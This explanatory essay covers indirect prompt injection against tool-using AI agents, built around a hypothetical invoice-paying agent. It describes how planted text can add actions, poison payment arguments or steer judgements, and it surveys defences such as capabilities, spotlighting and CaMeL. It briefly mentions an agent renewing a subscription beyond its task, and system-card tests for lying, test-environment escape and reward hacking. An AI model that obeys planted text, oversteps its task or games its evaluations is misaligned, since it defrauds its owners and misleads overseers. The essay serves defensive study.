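# Prompt injection that redirects a single decision of an authorised AI agent

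## How one decision of someone else's agent can be redirected

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Its owner, the person or organisation that deploys it, gives it credentials for those tools and can stop it. Much of what an agent reads during a task, such as emails, web pages, invoices and comments on a shared document, comes from neither the owner nor the user. Anyone who can write such material can use it to try to steer the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. A decision is redirected when the attack changes one action, one detail of an action or one judgement while the rest of the work goes on as the owner intended.

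### The agent's loop

A firm might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The firm writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which set out the agent's job, tools and limits. An accounts clerk, the user, asks the agent to pay the invoices that came in this week. Software around the model joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request into one text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, the details the tool needs to run. The first call might list the files in the invoice folder. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the earlier text and passes it all back to the model. Later calls might open an invoice, then look up the supplier, then make a payment, with a payee, an account number and an amount as its arguments. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of a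 tool call.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle, and *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) formalises it. The action at step *t* depends on the user's task, the tool descriptions and a history (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where each *a* is an earlier action and each *o* is its result. So once the agent has opened a supplier's invoice, the invoice is part of the input to later decisions, including which account number to enter.

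All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Developers usually put tags around each part to mark its role (system, user, tool output, or the model's own reasoning), as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes. The roles carry different authority, and the model should use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and the model has to learn to respect them.

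David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases. A programmer can send commands and values to a database engine separately, so that the engine can never run the values as commands. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, so David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

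In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, the style of a text had more influence than its tags on whether a model represented it internally as its own reasoning. They trained classifiers on the model's internal activations, wrapping identical text in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. For passages written in the style of the model's reasoning, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's own reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when the tags were removed, and 85% when tags marked everything as the user's words. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion about the role of text was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. Such measurements need access to a model's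 internals, so applying this explanation to closed commercial models is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

### Direct and indirect injection

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join a developer's instructions and untrusted text into one string. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker without access to the application leaves the text where the application is likely to retrieve it.

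In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types text meant to override the owner's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places content in material the agent will read, so that the agent acts on it against its user's wishes. The user is then a victim and may never see the attacker's text.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this attack on agents "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, defines it as a type of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. One such action is enough to meet the definition, even though "hijacking" suggests control of the whole agent.

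### One invoice out of forty

Suppose the clerk's folder holds forty invoices, and one of them contains text that an attacker planted for the agent to read. The agent pays thirty-nine suppliers correctly and sends the fortieth payment to the attacker.

The attacker controlled only the contents of one document. Wang and colleagues set the same limit in their tests. Their attacker can write emails, reviews or transaction notes, and may know the task and the public description of the tools, but cannot alter the user's request, the system instructions, the tools or any protected record. In one of their illustrations, the firm's record of the payee stays correct, but the money still goes to an account that the attacker supplied. The firm also keeps control of the agent in the ordinary sense. If somebody notices the problem, the firm can read the log, query the payment with its bank, correct the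 books or switch the agent off.

The example is close to the tasks that researchers use. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, includes one in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. One of the attacker's goals in the same banking environment is to get money transferred to their own account.

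The stray payment can come about in three ways, which matter because they leave different traces.

The agent may make the forty payments that are due and an added one that nobody requested, which is an added action. Anthropic gives a similar example in its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: a user asks for a summary of an inbox, and the agent also forwards a month of internal messages to an outsider. A reviewer can find an added action by comparing the log with the user's request, because nothing in the request corresponds to it.

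An injection can alter a single argument of a tool call, which Wang and colleagues call parameter poisoning. The log then shows forty payments for forty invoices, with one wrong account number. The agent was supposed to call the payment tool and to take some details, such as amounts and due dates, from documents. The only sign of the attack is that the account number came from an invoice, which may determine what the firm owes but should not determine which account it pays.

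An attack that sways the agent's judgement is even harder to detect. Suppose the owner lets the agent either pay an invoice or hold it for a person to review, and the planted text changes the agent's decision on a doubtful invoice from "hold" to "pay". The agent is authorised to do either, the payee is the company named on the invoice, and the amount matches. The attacker changed the agent's assessment of the invoice. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where hidden text in one candidate's CV secures an interview. Greshake and colleagues found related behaviour in early search assistants, which could misreport search results, show sources selectively or run further searches for evidence that supported a planted claim. To detect this kind of attack, the owner needs some idea of what the agent would have decided without the planted text, and people may not agree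 on that when the decision is close.

The three forms describe what came out of the agent. How the model took the planted text is a separate matter, and Choi and colleagues have a compact way to write it down. Let *I* stand for the instructions, *T* for trusted data such as a sender's address that the mail service itself filled in, *U* for untrusted data such as the body of the email, and *A* for the attacker's addition, which always enters through *U*. In what they call instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the addition were part of its instructions:

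LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if the addition were a trusted fact:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

Under the first equation the agent takes up the attacker's task, while under the second it continues the user's task but gets a fact wrong. Either can misdirect a payment, so an agent that never obeys a stranger's instructions could still pay the wrong account because it believed something false that a stranger told it.

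### Cases that look similar

A thief who steals the firm's banking credentials can also misdirect a payment, but the firm can shut the thief out by revoking the credentials. Replacing credentials would not help in the invoice case, because the attacker never held any and the new ones would go to the same agent, which would read the same invoice. In computer security, such an agent is called a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

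A clerk who tells the agent to pay a cousin is misusing it, and the agent should refuse because the request itself is wrong. Anthropic tests for this kind of misuse separately from injection. One of its tests gives a coding agent 61 malicious requests, and Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of them over repeated runs. Refusing would not solve the problem of the planted invoice, because the clerk's request was legitimate and the firm needs to pay its suppliers.

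An agent might also have bad aims of its own. Anthropic looks for those in another part of the same system card, under headings such as lying, attempts to escape a restricted test environment, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the job. A practical way to tell such an agent from an injected one is to remove the planted text and run the task again. Wang and colleagues build their test set on that comparison, with 144 pairs of runs that share a user task and differ in whether attacker-controlled content is present. If the payment is misdirected only when the text is present, the text is the cause, because a hidden aim of the agent's own would not generally depend on one supplier's paperwork.

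The last related attack is lasting takeover of the agent. Greshake and colleagues described how an injection could persist across sessions by being copied into an assistant's memory, and how a compromised model could fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. The redirected payment needs neither, and next week's run, on a folder without the injection, works correctly. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, though. If the agent also saved the false account number to the supplier register, next month's payment would go to that account too, because of the bad record and without any further influence on the agent.

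### How researchers count success

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or test cases in which the attacker achieved their aim. Studies define cases and success differently. Debenedetti and colleagues pair each user task with the attacker goals for its environment, which gives 629 cases from 97 user tasks. A program then checks the state of the simulated accounts and inboxes. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the attacker's intended value appears in a tool call that ran.

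A success rate per attempt understates the danger from an attacker who can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 1% rate per attempt would become about 14% within fifteen. Real attacks do not follow this formula closely. In the 2025 tests, on an agent built on a late-2024 model, CAISI tried five attacker goals once each and then 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each goal had had a 57% chance on every try, the average after 25 tries would have been practically 100%. It was lower because the goals differed a great deal, and in CAISI's breakdown, some succeeded far more often than the average and others far less.

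The rates have since fallen for the most resistant models. On a benchmark of attacks from public competitions, run by the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that an attacker's probability of success against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% in one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. These figures also depend on the test. In July 2026 Anthropic reported rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% in one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, but the September card put the same model at 0.4% and 4.8%. In between, the benchmark had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testers had begun running the models with their blocking classifiers on, which can pass a request to an older model. Comparing two models therefore means little unless both faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

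Researchers also count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In one of Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario, which gives a success rate of 0.07% by attempt and 14% by scenario. For the firm, the rate by scenario is more relevant if a fraudster can send invoices easily and unnoticed, and the rate by attempt is more relevant if each failure risks discovery. The number of attempts also matters. In a competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts, and at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models.

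"Within *k* attempts" is also ambiguous, since it can mean one attack repeated *k* times, as in CAISI's 25 tries, or *k* different attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes use a version of the second meaning, counting a case as lost if any attack in a collection works. Repeating an attack exploits the randomness in a model's output, while trying different attacks may find a weakness that the first one missed.

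An agent that paid nobody would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also report benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks it completes during an attack. *AgentDojo*'s definition also requires that the agent cause no side effect that serves the attacker, so an agent that pays all forty suppliers but makes an extra transfer for the attacker still fails.

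An attack that alters arguments tends to defeat the user's task as well, because a payment to the wrong account leaves the supplier unpaid. Wang and colleagues ran an undefended agent on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and measured a benign utility of 90.28%, an attack success rate of 93.06% and a utility under attack of 3.47%. The last figure could equally come from an agent that broke down or from one that got a single value wrong in almost every task, since the scoring gives no credit for the thirty-nine correct payments. The success rate also does not measure how much the attacker gained. CAISI's 57% average covers five goals, and it gives sending a harmless email the same weight as copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

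## Why owning and authorising the agent does not protect it

The firm in the invoice example chose its agent, issued the agent's credentials and can switch it off at any time, yet the fortieth payment goes to the attacker. Security engineers worked out how this can happen long before language models existed, while studying ordinary programs that act for people with different access rights. Their explanation concerns how computers decide whether to permit an action, and most of it applies to agents.

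### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described the case that gave the problem its name. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To let it write that file, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

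The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler held the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every component had followed its rules. Hardy shows why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could reject files outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject everything in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could reject (SYSX)BILL, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received its licence.

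According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler worked with authority from two sources. Users lent it their own rights by running it, and Tymshare gave it the licence. It needed the licence only to write the statistics and should have used the user's rights to write the debugging output, but it couldn't tell the operating system which to use for each file. The engineers added a command for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

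The compiler had what is called ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only needs to name an object and an operation, and the system grants permission based on the program's identity. Lecture slides from UT Austin teach the term with a version of Hardy's story, in which the user supplied only a name and the permission came from the compiler.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions. Let *U* be a user, *D* the deputy, and (*o*, *r*) a right *r* over an object *o*:

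1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the right.
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it.
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. As a consequence, *D* exercises the right.

A deputy can meet all four while holding exactly the permissions its owner meant it to have.

### What a valid login establishes

In the invoice case, the attacker has no right to pay money out of the firm's account, but the agent does. The planted text acts as the request, and the agent makes the payment. When the call reaches the payment service, the login is valid, the agent has permission to use the payment tool, and the amount is within its limit. The log entry looks like the other thirty-nine. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this problem as an authorised agent being put to a use that was not intended.

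*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case involving several agents. A user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The first agent passes that request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who called it but has no way to detect that text in an email caused the call. A system that preserved the read-only restriction could block this payment. The firm with forty invoices has no such restriction, because it wants its agent to make payments.

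*After the identity fix*, a 2026 SC Media commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, sorts the usual controls by what they verify. Authentication establishes who the agent is, authorisation determines what it can access, and delegation records whose authority it is using. Kale argues that none of them establishes whether anyone asked for the action. Kale proposes attaching a signed record of the user's request and the declared operation to every tool call, so that the tool can refuse an operation that does not match. This would catch an agent that changes an email address when the user wanted a summary. It would be less effective for the fortieth invoice, because the clerk asked for payments and the agent is making one. The clerk never stated the account number, so the request contains nothing to compare it with.

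An agent can act outside its assigned purpose while staying within its permissions, even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody gave the agent the task of committing the firm to a contract. OpenAI advises organisations to establish who or what an agent is, on whose behalf it is acting and for what purpose. These details have to be quite specific to be useful, because "Paying this week's invoices, on behalf of the accounts clerk" fits a payment caused by prompt injection as well as the legitimate ones.

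Hardy's compiler had two distinct authorities that engineers could try to separate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that coding agents have only one. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it follows the user's request or text in a file. They looked in agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks. Only 11 had a counterpart with its protection intact, and 65 had none. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as the separation of privileges. Approval prompts and restricted environments limit what the whole agent can do, but they do not give text from a stranger less authority than text from the user.

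### Capabilities, and where they stop helping

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and the compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot give the compiler one. The operating system no longer needs to work out whose authority applies, because each request includes the capability that permits it.

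*Capability Myths Demolished* argues that capabilities are much better at avoiding confused deputies than access control lists, which record who may use each object. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* recommends capabilities for AI agents for the same reason.

The firm could give its agent one capability for each approved supplier, allowing payment only into the account the firm has on record. An account number planted in an invoice would then have no effect, because the agent could not pay into an account just by having its number. This would defeat the attack as first described.

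Capabilities do not fully solve the problem, because the compiler's job was simpler than the agent's. The user knew which file should receive the output and could supply the capability for it in advance, and the compiler's code fixed which capability to use for statistics and which for debugging. But the clerk hands over a folder and asks the agent to pay what is due, so the agent has to choose among the suppliers' capabilities by reading the invoices. A dishonest approved supplier could plant text that leads the agent to pay a bill twice, or to pay a doubtful one it should have held. Somebody also has to create a capability for each new supplier, and if the agent does so from the details on the invoice, the attacker's account gets one too.

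Hardy's compiler could not specify which authority to use. Capabilities let a program do this, but if planted text has changed the agent's choice, the agent will present a valid capability for the wrong payment.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) ties each capability to a purpose and narrows it whenever one agent delegates to another. This provably contains several attacks, including leaks to outside destinations that the task does not authorise and attempts to reuse revoked permissions. But the paper also proves that no capability monitor can prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders if the monitor ignores the content and quantity of what is sent there. The theorem is about data, but a similar gap exists for payments, since a monitor that checks only whether a supplier is on the approved list would not block an inflated payment to that supplier. The firm would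 also need limits on the payments themselves, or a way to keep the invoice text from influencing the choice.

### A missing caller check at Meta

In the best-known recent incident to be called a "confused deputy" attack, outsiders used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts in spring 2026, without planting a document. Krebs on Security (2026) reported, from a video the hackers had released, that they asked the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant then sent that address a code they could use to reset the password. The entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 17 April as the start of the breach, 31 May as the date of discovery, and 20,225 people affected.

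Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the mechanism slightly differently, with reset links going to addresses that did not belong to the accounts. According to Meta, the assistant worked as intended, but a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from comparing the address with the one on file. The letter gives 37 affected users in Nebraska as an upper bound, because some of the account owners may have logged in themselves. The total number of affected users is probably an upper bound too.

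Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* proposes a fix of a few lines of code. Before the software changes a recovery address, it checks that the logged-in session belongs to the account's owner. The session's identity comes from the login, not the conversation, so a stranger cannot get past the check by persuading the assistant. This would have stopped the takeovers. The failure is close to the confused deputy defined in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an agent that acts for a user who lacks a permission the agent holds. In that paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary.

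By this narrower definition, the poisoned invoice is not a confused-deputy attack. The clerk started the task and is authorised to have suppliers paid, so checking the clerk's permissions reveals no problem. The four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity* do cover the case, provided the attacker's text counts as a request. A defence against confused deputies in the narrow sense may therefore do nothing about planted text.

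In a scenario from Kale's commentary, a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, and hidden text in the document leads the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. The outcome is much like that of the Instagram attacks. If the account belongs to the user who asked for the summary, Stack Overflow's ownership check will pass, because the rightful owner is logged in. Meta's planned repair would do better here because it compares the address with existing account information before any reset, so it would reject an unknown address whoever appears to be asking. But it does not resolve cases where the account holder might want to register a new address.

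### Which abilities a redirected payment needs

Two rules of thumb from 2025 describe which combinations of abilities make an agent dangerous. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent with all three to find private information and send it out, but removing any one prevents the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such flaws, and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave.

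A redirected payment requires untrusted content and a tool that can move money. The attacker does not need to learn anything from the firm's files or get data out, so a firm could keep its private records away from the agent, block every outgoing email and web request, and still lose the money. The firm also cannot use the vendors' usual fix, because the agent's job is to send money out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on Willison's list but widens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

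- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A payment changes state, and a firm's bank account is surely a sensitive system, so the invoice agent has all three properties. Under Meta's rule, it should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

The firm cannot easily give up any of the three properties. To remove A, the agent would have to read only material from trusted authors, which would exclude new suppliers and fail if an attacker got into a trusted supplier's mailbox. Without B, the agent would have no account to pay from. In Meta's example, a travel assistant handles C by asking a person to confirm every booking or deposit. The firm's clerk could then have to confirm forty account numbers a week, each looking much like any other. Meta acknowledges that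 users may confirm warnings blindly.

The rule is also weaker against attacks on the agent's judgement. Suppose the agent reads invoices and the firm's records, but only recommends "pay" or "hold" to a clerk. It has A and B without C, so it satisfies the rule. Planted text can still sway the recommendation, and a clerk who relies on it will make the payment. Meta says the rule does not protect against "lower consequence" results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. A bad recommendation is misinformation of this kind, but the firm may lose as much as if the agent had made the payment itself.

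### A confusable deputy or a deceived employee

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI both expect some attacks to get through, but they explain the weakness differently. Writing for the centre, David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that they cannot do the same for a language model. Owners should therefore assume that an attacker can reach any tool the model can call, and use ordinary software to limit what the tools do. If the remaining risk is too great, David C suggests, the task may not suit a language model.

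David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. After opening a supplier's invoice, the agent could do only what the supplier may do. Suppliers can send the firm a bill but cannot pay themselves from its account, so planted text would gain the attacker nothing. The rule would tie requests to the rights of whoever made them, a link that was missing at Tymshare. It would also stop the agent from paying any invoice it had read, so the firm would have to separate reading from paying.

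OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks the company has seen now look less like blunt commands and more like the plausible messages that fraudsters send to staff. A filter that screens incoming text then has to recognise a lie, often without the context it needs. OpenAI bases its defence on the example of a support clerk who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the clerk, so it uses separate software to limit how much any customer can receive.

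The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading, and prompt injection does differ from a scam in at least one important way. A clerk who receives a forged letter knows it is a letter and can doubt who wrote it, but a model can misidentify the source of a text altogether, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. A model may therefore treat some planted text as authoritative even if the text is not persuasive.

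Each explanation fits one of the two mechanisms that Choi and colleagues distinguish. When a model treats planted text as an instruction, the missing boundary that David C describes explains the failure well. When the model accepts a false account number as fact, even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not help, because the number is data. OpenAI's comparison fits this second case better, since the agent is much like an employee who trusts a forged letterhead.

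OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person could, though it adds that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. David C, by contrast, doubts that training will ever remove the weakness. Both give nearly the same advice to an owner deploying an agent today, which is to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

### Why the argument gives no success rate

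Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time a user named it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, so an agent may pay the wrong account on one run and the right one on the next. The access control argument shows that a valid login and a permitted tool will not stop the payment once the agent has chosen the wrong account, but it does not show how often the agent will choose it.

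OpenAI's account of ChatGPT shows that the success of attacks can vary widely, even though the permissions involved could be identical. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing when the user made a particular request. But in most of the cases that OpenAI knows of, attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

Li and colleagues state that their thirteen experiments on three coding agents test whether a boundary holds, not how often an attack succeeds. The Meta figures don't provide a success rate either, because they count affected accounts but not failed attempts. Those attackers also got in through a missing check on the address, rather than by planting text for a model to read. To estimate the odds of a successful attack, an owner needs to run repeated trials on the particular model and task, and run them again when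 the model changes, even if every permission stays the same.

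## What isolating untrusted input can guarantee

If one agent cannot safely both read strangers' text and make payments, the firm can try to split the two jobs. This is strict, or structural, isolation. It keeps a stranger's text entirely away from the model that chooses the actions, and only then can anyone prove a limit on what the text can do. People also use "isolation" for weaker defences that mark or filter the text and then pass it to that model.

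### Marking and filtering

The best-known way of marking text is spotlighting, which *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes in several versions. In the simplest, the software puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Another version, datamarking, replaces every space in the document with a symbol. *AgentDojo* includes the simple version, which wraps every tool result in double angle brackets, as *RAISED* (2026) explains. For Gemini, Google tried inserting a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) estimates that this roughly doubles the number of tokens in the marked passages, which are usually a small part of the prompt.

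Spotlighting works only to the extent that the model follows the marks. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style had more influence than its tags, so a model may not always follow the marks. Marks also can't protect against a false account number, because the number is data and would be correctly marked as such.

A detector is a separate model that reads each tool result and blocks it if it looks like an attack. It has to be fast, so it is usually smaller than the model it protects. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out that an attacker can then disguise an instruction so that only the larger model can interpret it. A detector as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. Attackers who know which detector they face often get past it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues,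 2025) accepts that detectors make attacks harder, since the attacker has to get past two models, but concludes that they cannot guarantee anything.

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, filter more aggressively. Before each tool call, they ask the model what data it expects, in what format and within what limits, and then pass on only the data that fit. If the agent needs an email address, it gets the address without the rest of the contact record. Combined with a second filter for long passages, this kept the average success rate of standard *AgentDojo* attacks below 1% on three open-weight models. It would not help much with the fortieth invoice, because a fraudster's account number has the same format as any other. The second filter shows long passages to a model and removes the parts that trigger a tool call, so the defence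 again depends on how a model reacts to the attacker's text.

### Keeping the text from the model that acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two language models and an ordinary program, the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment. When a tool returns an email, the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. If the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller gets one from the quarantined model, stores it as $VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model reads neither the email nor the summary. It may receive the quarantined model's output only when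 that output is a choice from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the choice is in the set.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, it makes the assistant worse to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would defeat its protection. An attacker might also persuade the user to paste the text in.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include the dual-model pattern among six designs based on the rule that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The strictest design, the action selector, translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the results, so planted text cannot influence its choice of action.

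In plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss's address. Instructions planted in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, but they can change the body of the email. Code-then-execute replaces the fixed list with a program but has the same weakness.

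In the map-reduce design, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is included among the invoices, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a real invoice. The remaining design, context minimisation, deletes the user's text before the model composes its reply, mainly to protect against hostile or careless users.

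All six design patterns restrict what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it relies on the current kind of language model.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, aims to close a gap in the dual-model pattern. In the paper's example, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes. But the quarantined model has to read them to find the address, and planted text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

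The paper's system is called CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Its privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the clerk's request, a simplified plan might be:

```
for file in list_invoices("this week"):
    bill = quarantined_model("Find the account number and amount", file)
    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The privileged model writes this program from the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, before anything opens an invoice. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs it step by step. At the second line, the interpreter gives the file to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return its answer in a set format.

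The interpreter also records where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the output of every call carries two tags, one for its sources and one for who may read it. The file came from outside the firm, so `bill.account` and anything the program computes from it are also tagged as coming from outside. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, which is a short function written for that tool. The firm's policy for `pay` could require an account number from a trusted source. If the number fails the test, the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the clerk.

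*CaMeLoT* checks the plan before the program starts. It translates the plan into a form that can be tested against the owner's rules by a model checker, a tool that examines every possible run of a program. If the plan fails, *CaMeLoT* sends it back to the privileged model for repair. At that stage it can't always tell where data will come from. For example, a calendar entry may come from the user or from somebody else. *CaMeLoT* treats such data as untrusted.

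### What the guarantee covers

Whereas an ordinary agent's next action depends on everything it has read so far, CaMeL's plan π depends only on the user's request *q* and the tool descriptions *F*:

π = P(*q*, *F*)

The planner P never receives untrusted text, so no wording in that text can change which actions P plans. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, and it does not depend on how well either model resists injection.

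Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this property control flow integrity. The planner fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Splitting the models does not provide data flow security, which would also stop untrusted text from altering the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches. If the plan has the agent pay overdue invoices today and leave the rest until Friday, text in an invoice can affect when the payment goes out, but it cannot add a payment for which the plan has no step.

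Foerster and colleagues use "branch steering" to mean an attack on an agent's choice between branches of its plan. They tested it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to a website the attacker controlled. The plan already had a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the attack didn't need to add an action.

Whether a fixed plan stops an attack depends on what the attacker wants. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted the 144 combinations of user task and attack in *AgentDojo*'s banking environment. In 97, the attack requires a tool call or file access that would not normally appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a transfer when the user asked only for a summary of transactions. In the other 47, the attacker could succeed using only calls already in the plan. A fixed plan should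 therefore stop about two thirds of these attacks, and policies have to stop the rest. The fortieth invoice belongs with the 47, because the plan already includes paying invoices.

CaMeL's guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If a clerk pastes part of a fraudster's email into the request, the fraudster's text can influence the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), written for a security company, raises this problem and several others. Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, which becomes difficult in an organisation with hundreds of tools. Private information can also leak through signals that CaMeL does not block, such as how long a program runs, how often a loop repeats or whether an error occurs.

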